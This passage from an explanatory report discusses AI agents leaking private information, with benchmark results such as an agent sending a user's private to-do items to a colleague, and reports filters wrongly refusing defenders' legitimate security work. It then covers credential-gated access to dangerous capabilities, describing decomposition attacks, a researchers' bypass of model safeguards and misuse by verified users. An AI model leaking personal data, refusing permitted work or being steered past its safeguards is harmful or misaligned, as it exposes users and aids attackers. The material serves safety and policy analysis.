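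The tasks were deliberately tempting, so an agent doing ordinary tasks would probably choose forbidden tools less often. The zero rate of forbidden tool use doesn't depend on how tempting the tasks were, because the software blocks those tools whatever the model chooses. That rate doesn't measure how the model uses its permitted tools.

Separate deployments can't control what people do with an answer. The doctor could copy a list of patients from the ward assistant and paste it into the newsletter assistant. Byun and Li explicitly leave such flows of information aside. Labels that follow data through a task, like those in FlowSeal and SPA, could list the allowed purposes as well as the permitted readers, but they would work only while the text stays in systems that check them. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a design proposal without experiments, would check the purpose of every search and log the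 reason for each decision, and the log would at least help an investigator.

Shared memory can also undo the separation, even when nobody copies any information. In an example from KC and colleagues, a cancer survivor tells a chatbot she fears the disease will return. The law in her country lets her leave the old diagnosis off an insurance application. When she later asks the same chatbot to help with the form, its draft leaves out the cancer but mentions her routine hospital check-ups and time off work for health reasons. The insurer's software then rates her as a higher risk. Each step may be lawful, but together they let her medical history count against her application.

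Some people already keep separate accounts or personas so that a chatbot doesn't bring up their disability in unrelated conversations, according to *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026). These users found a remembered detail more acceptable when it was relevant to the task and the chatbot said where it came from.

### Tests of contextual judgement

Even a deployment with one purpose leaves some choices to the model. If the doctor asks the ward assistant to write to Anna Novak's employer about sick leave, the letter needs to include the dates but not the infection. A tree of purposes is too coarse to separate the two, because both facts come from the same note and the letter has a legitimate purpose.

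The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* gives a fuller test. In this theory, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and the terms on which it is shared. KC and colleagues point out that the legal idea of purpose covers only part of this.

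Models have done poorly in several recent tests of whether they can make such judgements. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on everyday requests involving a user's messages, calendar and other personal applications. On average, the agents disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although Gemini was also the best at including the information each task required. In one longer test, a user asked for a status update for a colleague named Nora, and Opus sent her all twelve items on the user's to-do list, including private ones about a vet and a plumber.

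*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 936 tasks. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also depended on the surrounding software. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% of tasks with one agent framework and 45.0% with another. Over five runs of each task, Opus 5 leaked at least once in 46.0% of tasks. If each task had carried the same 32.5% risk on every run, that figure would have been about 86%, so the failures must cluster in certain tasks. A hospital could find many of these tasks by testing its own common requests.

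These rates are probably much higher than in normal use. Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that made other agents leak, and Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. Guo and colleagues also didn't give the tested agents the privacy rules used to judge them.

For *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) built 125 office tasks without selecting them for leaks. Nine older models disclosed something sensitive in 15.8–50.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it also passed on only 53% of the information that recipients needed. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) likewise found that models in simulated conversations shared private information both with the people who were supposed to get it and with people who weren't.

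Leak rates varied widely with the kind of information. In Guo and colleagues' tests, agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 84.7% of personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details. They were much better at identifying information that is sensitive almost everywhere than information that is sensitive only in some settings. Much of what the hospital has to protect is of the second kind, such as the date of an appointment, which looks harmless unless the appointment is at an addiction clinic.

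### Improving the model's choices

Goel and Gurevych reduced leaks by telling three models to name the recipient, and the norms that apply to that recipient, before writing anything. Leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2% of the tasks the models attempted, and the share of all tasks in which they included everything required rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. A separate filter that didn't know the task cut leaks from 37.7% to 10.2% of all tasks, but it removed so much useful information that the share with everything required fell from 63.3% to 22.5%.

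Limiting what the model receives also helps. *HEAMS* (2026) reports on 729 tasks in which assistants remembered facts about a user, only some of which were appropriate to the task. The table compares four arrangements, including a memory system called MilaMem with and without a rule to recall only what the task needs.

| What the model could use | Forbidden facts disclosed | Permitted facts included | Tasks with a helpful answer and no leak |
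|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.2% | 26.5% | 33.2% |
| All remembered facts in the input | 50.8% | 96.5% | 29.1% |
| MilaMem | 35.3% | 63.1% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with the rule | 16.7% | 57.5% | 46.0% |

The rule halved MilaMem's leaks with a small loss of permitted facts, but more than half of the tasks still ended with a leak, an unhelpful answer or both. Deciding what a task needs requires a judgement about context, so the rule only moves that judgement to an earlier step.

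Training can improve a model's judgement about which facts to disclose. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a method for training a small, 4-billion-parameter model. In a test where facts about a user built up over 48 tasks, the untrained version disclosed about 26% of the protected details at least once, while the trained version stayed below 5%. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning on harmless data can damage a model's ability to tell necessary facts from inappropriate ones. A hospital that fine-tunes its assistant to write better discharge letters would therefore have to retest the assistant's privacy judgement.

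For some requests, there may be no agreed answer to test against. According to *Say Something Else* (2026), people often disagree about what counts as a privacy violation. Guo and colleagues avoided the problem by having a language model judge each item from three attitudes to privacy and keeping only the items on which all three agreed. A hospital can't leave out the disputed cases, so if doctors disagree about whether an employer may learn which ward a patient was on, it has to choose a rule. If the rule forbids sharing the ward, the hospital can remove it from the record before the model writes the letter.

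## How do AI companies decide who may use dangerous capabilities?

A hospital knows the jobs of the doctors it employs, but an AI company usually knows much less about its users, some of whom ask about viruses or breaking into computers.

Wybitul gives the example question "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" A vaccine developer needs the answer, but so does somebody who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. A filter that judges only the words can't tell the two requesters apart, a problem Wybitul calls the *dual-use dilemma*.

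A model that refuses can't help the vaccine developer, but one that answers is open to a *decomposition attack*, in which somebody splits a plainly harmful request into ordinary questions and combines the answers. Making the model more resistant to jailbreaks doesn't help much, because each question looks harmless. Users can also lie about their laboratory or job, so Wybitul wants evidence from outside the chat, such as an identity check, a confirmed employer or an official certificate.

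### A credential for each kind of knowledge

Wybitul's proposal has four parts:

1. Experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by field and risk.
2. The company chooses a credential for each category.
3. As the model writes an answer, software works out which category it belongs to.
4. The software compares that category with the user's credentials and responds.

In pathogen biology, basic knowledge would be open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR would require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate.

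The software's response can depend on the risk and on how certain the classification is. If an answer clearly belongs to a restricted category, the software blocks it and shows the user which credential would unlock it. In a doubtful case, it might let the model write the answer but log the exchange in more detail and review the text before releasing it. People who repeatedly try to get restricted answers could face tighter limits.

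Drawing up the categories of knowledge would take work, because existing safety rules mostly list organisms and compounds. Producing a dangerous pathogen involves obtaining it, cultivating it, purifying it and using special equipment, and experts would have to rate the knowledge behind each step. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the precursors of controlled chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves, so such a breakdown is sometimes possible. But some harmful projects may require only knowledge that harmless work also needs.

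Judging an answer by its wording makes more sense for dangerous capabilities than it did in the hospital, where the filter had to infer which record an answer came from. Here the harm depends on what the answer lets somebody do, regardless of which texts the model learned it from.

The classifier can still be wrong, especially if it is a small, fast model checking a more capable one. Wybitul suggests an alternative that uses modules somewhat like GRAM's. A virology module would switch on whenever the model needed its knowledge of virology, and software would detect this and check the user's credentials. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid detection would lose access to the knowledge stored in it. This approach is only theoretical so far.

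### How many requests would need a check?

Wybitul estimated the effect of a very crude system that required a credential for every question about pathogens. The estimate used a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans, which Anthropic had grouped by topic. Topics whose names contained fragments such as "virus", "bacteria" or "patho" made up 0.85% of the total. A similar count for all of biology came to 2.98%.

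At that rate, 850 of every 100,000 requests would trigger a check. Wybitul treats this figure as an upper bound because real categories would be narrower. He compares it with the roughly 0.5% of queries that Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers wrongly refused. If anything, the comparison is unfair to the proposal, because a qualified user has to prove her identity only once, whereas someone whom a filter wrongly refuses gets no answer.

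The estimate is rough. The search terms included "neuro" and "genet", which cover a lot of work unrelated to infection, and the search missed relevant questions filed under other topics. It also left out companies that connect their own software to Claude, which probably include many drug developers. An average also doesn't show how unevenly the check would affect people. Most would never notice it, but a virologist might run into it all day until she had the right certificate.

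### Anthropic: one model with two sets of filters

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, so filters are the main limit on what Fable's users can do. Anthropic gives users access to Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for biomedical research organisations.

The cybersecurity programme has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

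| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | authorised tests of systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | organisations and individuals | organisations | organisations |
| Approved users | no default limit | up to 75 | up to 25 |
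| Target for a decision | two days | two weeks | none |

An individual shows a government photo ID, describes the work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration details and states that it has certain protections, such as two-step sign-in.

Applicants for Red Team Access must also attest to background checks and company-controlled devices, and supply evidence that they do this work. For example, a testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation, and an in-house team can submit a security audit together with its testers' qualifications. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

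Approval relaxes only the cybersecurity filters, so a penetration tester gets no extra help with virology. This limit fits the principle of least privilege. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. A firm that wants to use its access on behalf of clients needs a separate approval. Its clients may then receive finished work that its staff have reviewed, but may not query the model themselves.

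Before October, the verification programme had a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic offered Mythos through a separate programme, Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations an early version. Glasswing began with about 50 participants, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic added 150 more in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said at the time that neither Anthropic nor, as far as the company knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. A few days later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with unusually cautious filters.

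On 12 June, three days after that release, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had not recorded its users' nationality and had no reliable way to check it in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government then approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 US organisations (The News International, *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*, 2026) and lifted the controls on 30 June.

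### OpenAI: fewer refusals and separate models

OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, covers only cybersecurity. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI started it in February 2026 with automated identity checks and announced further tiers in April. Adults and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which is for defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red is for more advanced, authorised security testing, and only organisations can apply.

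OpenAI relaxes its safeguards by different amounts for different models:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | standard safeguards | fewer refusals | fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | standard safeguards | standard safeguards | fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | no access | no access | fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | no access | no access | fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

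Individuals who want OpenAI's trusted cyber access must pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer check like those banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key. Organisations may have to explain their security work and how they plan to use the models.

After approval, an administrator still has to enable access for particular users or projects. Someone using OpenAI's coding app must then switch Daybreak on for a request.

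OpenAI uses two kinds of limit. People outside the programme can also use GPT-6.2 Astra, but safeguards block some of its abilities. GPT-6 Cyber is a separate model with its own admission check. Someone who tricked the public version of Astra might reach abilities that its safeguards normally block, but would still have no access to GPT-6 Cyber. How much that matters depends on how much more GPT-6 Cyber can do than Astra.

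### Do the restrictions slow down defenders?

Software that finds security holes can help system owners fix them or help criminals exploit them. Anthropic's public models therefore block most cybersecurity work, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges. A defender whose request is blocked during an attack may lose valuable time.

Approval can be quick. In AppSec Santa (2026), one researcher reports a block in the morning and an approval that afternoon. But Red Team reviews are taking longer than their two-week target because of high demand, so a company needs to apply well before an emergency. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn approved users to expect some wrongful refusals, but their guides don't give a rate, so it's hard to judge how much approval helps.

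Companies can also narrow what the filters block. Anthropic loosened the public filters a little in September, when Fable 5.1 began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code.

The benefits to approved users seem large. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), some participants in an earlier limited-access programme reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen reviewed eight live systems in twelve days, which the firm says would have taken a larger team several months. The participants supplied these figures themselves. The figures don't show how many of the flaws people would have found with a weaker model, but they do suggest that excluding a competent defender has a real downside.

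### Researchers without the right credentials

Requiring credentials favours people who work for established institutions in countries where these services are widely available. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Independent researchers can get only the lowest tier from OpenAI or Anthropic, regardless of skill. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year and employs two certified testers.

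Checks also reject people by mistake. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company reports passing the identity check but still getting a refusal. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. OpenAI's support staff replied that they had no way to take the case further. This is one person's account, but it fits OpenAI's published rules, which don't let support staff override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also removed some individual users' access because of an error in its verification process, and asked them to apply again.

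Wybitul recommends working with regional authorities and letting staff approve people manually when they can't get the usual certificate. Anthropic accepts several kinds of evidence, including published research and conference talks, and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

Wybitul also argues that a company can avoid making anyone worse off by requiring credentials only for requests it would otherwise refuse. People who don't qualify are refused as before, and those who do can now get help. This works only if the public filters stay the same. Once professionals have a separate route, a company may find it easier to tighten the filters for everybody else, and an unaffiliated researcher would then lose help she used to get. Using credentials to stop decomposition attacks necessarily takes help away from people who don't qualify, because it means restricting ordinary questions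 that the model now answers.

### More access in exchange for more monitoring

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the program as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring to get Claude with fewer filters. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data, and it requires that people be able to review exchanges its software flags. The stored data is sensitive because a tester's conversations may describe security holes that nobody has fixed yet, and the verification records link those conversations to a named person and employer.

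Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* also raises the possibility of government access, noting that Anthropic's 30-day retention period matches one in a White House order on sharing new models with the government before release. This is weak evidence of surveillance, because the order's framework is for sharing models, not customers' conversations.

Wybitul suggests analysing logs with tools that protect privacy, such as Anthropic's Clio, which studies patterns of use. Anthropic also exempts some organisations from data retention, and plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI handles data retention in a separate agreement, and requires what it calls Private Safety Processing when a project uses GPT-6 Cyber without ordinary retention. A company that sees less of what its customers do is less likely to notice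 misuse, which limits how far these privacy measures can go.

### Shared and stolen accounts

A verified account is valuable to a criminal who couldn't get one honestly, because it has fewer filters than a public account. If 200 organisations each had 75 approved users, and thieves took over one account in a thousand each year, they would gain about 15 accounts annually.

The companies have tightened sign-in for this reason. OpenAI requires individual members to have a physical key whose secret can't be copied to another device. It can withdraw access if a member loses the key or turns off the account's extra security. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also accepts requests only from approved network addresses. Anthropic requires customers on its lowest tier to replace their *API keys*, the long passwords that programs use, at least every seven days, and will stop accepting API keys for the programme from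 15 December 2026. These measures make it harder to steal or lend an account, although a colleague can still use an unlocked computer.

Some accounts give access to more people than need it. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user, so an accountant at a small security firm gets it along with the analysts. Larger customers can assign access by role or workspace. If a customer exceeds its limit on Red Team users in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose access until it is back within the limit, so administrators have a strong reason to keep the list short.

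### After someone is admitted

Admission checks establish who somebody is and, at the higher tiers, whether they do security work, but not what they will do later. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its checks won't prevent all misuse and treats them as an addition to its other safeguards.

Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 20 intend harm. If the checks reject 90% of those 20 and 5% of the honest applicants, they admit two attackers and turn away 499 honest people. Admitting two attackers is much better than admitting 20, but those two now face weaker filters than an anonymous user does.

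Credential checks are least useful against misuse by people who have the credentials. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Anthropic published a report in September 2026 on five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. A check of scientific qualifications might have approved some of these scientists. The five cases don't show how common misuse is, because nobody knows how many others Anthropic missed.

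The permitted purpose is also hard to enforce. OpenAI allows members to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. A request to attack a server looks the same whether or not its owner has agreed, so OpenAI mostly relies on members to tell the truth. Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the system approves each test in advance. Anthropic can hold the teams to that promise, but the model can't verify the approval for each request.

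This is why both companies keep some filters in place after approval, along with monitoring and the power to withdraw access. The filters and monitoring could catch a member who starts asking for help with extortion, but they are much less likely to catch one who runs ordinary-looking tests on somebody else's network.

### Models that anyone can download

All these arrangements depend on the company running the model itself. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run it on their own computers without an account or credentials, and without anyone else logging their use. They can also leave out any filter the developer supplied. Restrictions on other companies' models then block access only to capabilities that the published model lacks.

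When Anthropic investigated the Amazon researchers' way around Fable 5's safeguards, it tested whether other models could find the same software vulnerabilities. Several could, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The new classifier that blocked the technique in Fable 5 therefore withheld little from an attacker who could use Kimi, and it interrupted legitimate programming more often.

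The government had restricted Anthropic's models over the bypass, so the company had an interest in showing that it was minor. The test also covered only the vulnerabilities in one report. Anthropic maintains that the bypass didn't reach the abilities that set Mythos apart, so Kimi's success doesn't show that an attacker could do without Mythos.

Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks partly by *capability gain*, or how much they let someone do beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, allow. The same test makes sense for access tiers. A restriction can justify the burden it puts on defenders while the model can do something dangerous that freely available models can't. Once a downloadable model can do the same thing, the restriction mainly affects people who follow the rules. Even a temporary lead may be worth protecting, because defenders can use it to find and fix weaknesses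 before attackers have equally good tools.

A developer that wants to publish its model's weights could still create two tiers by removing a capability from the public copy and keeping the full model for verified users. GRAM and REX are possible ways to remove the capability, though further training may restore some of it. The developer also can't take the weights back if they turn out to be more dangerous than it thought.
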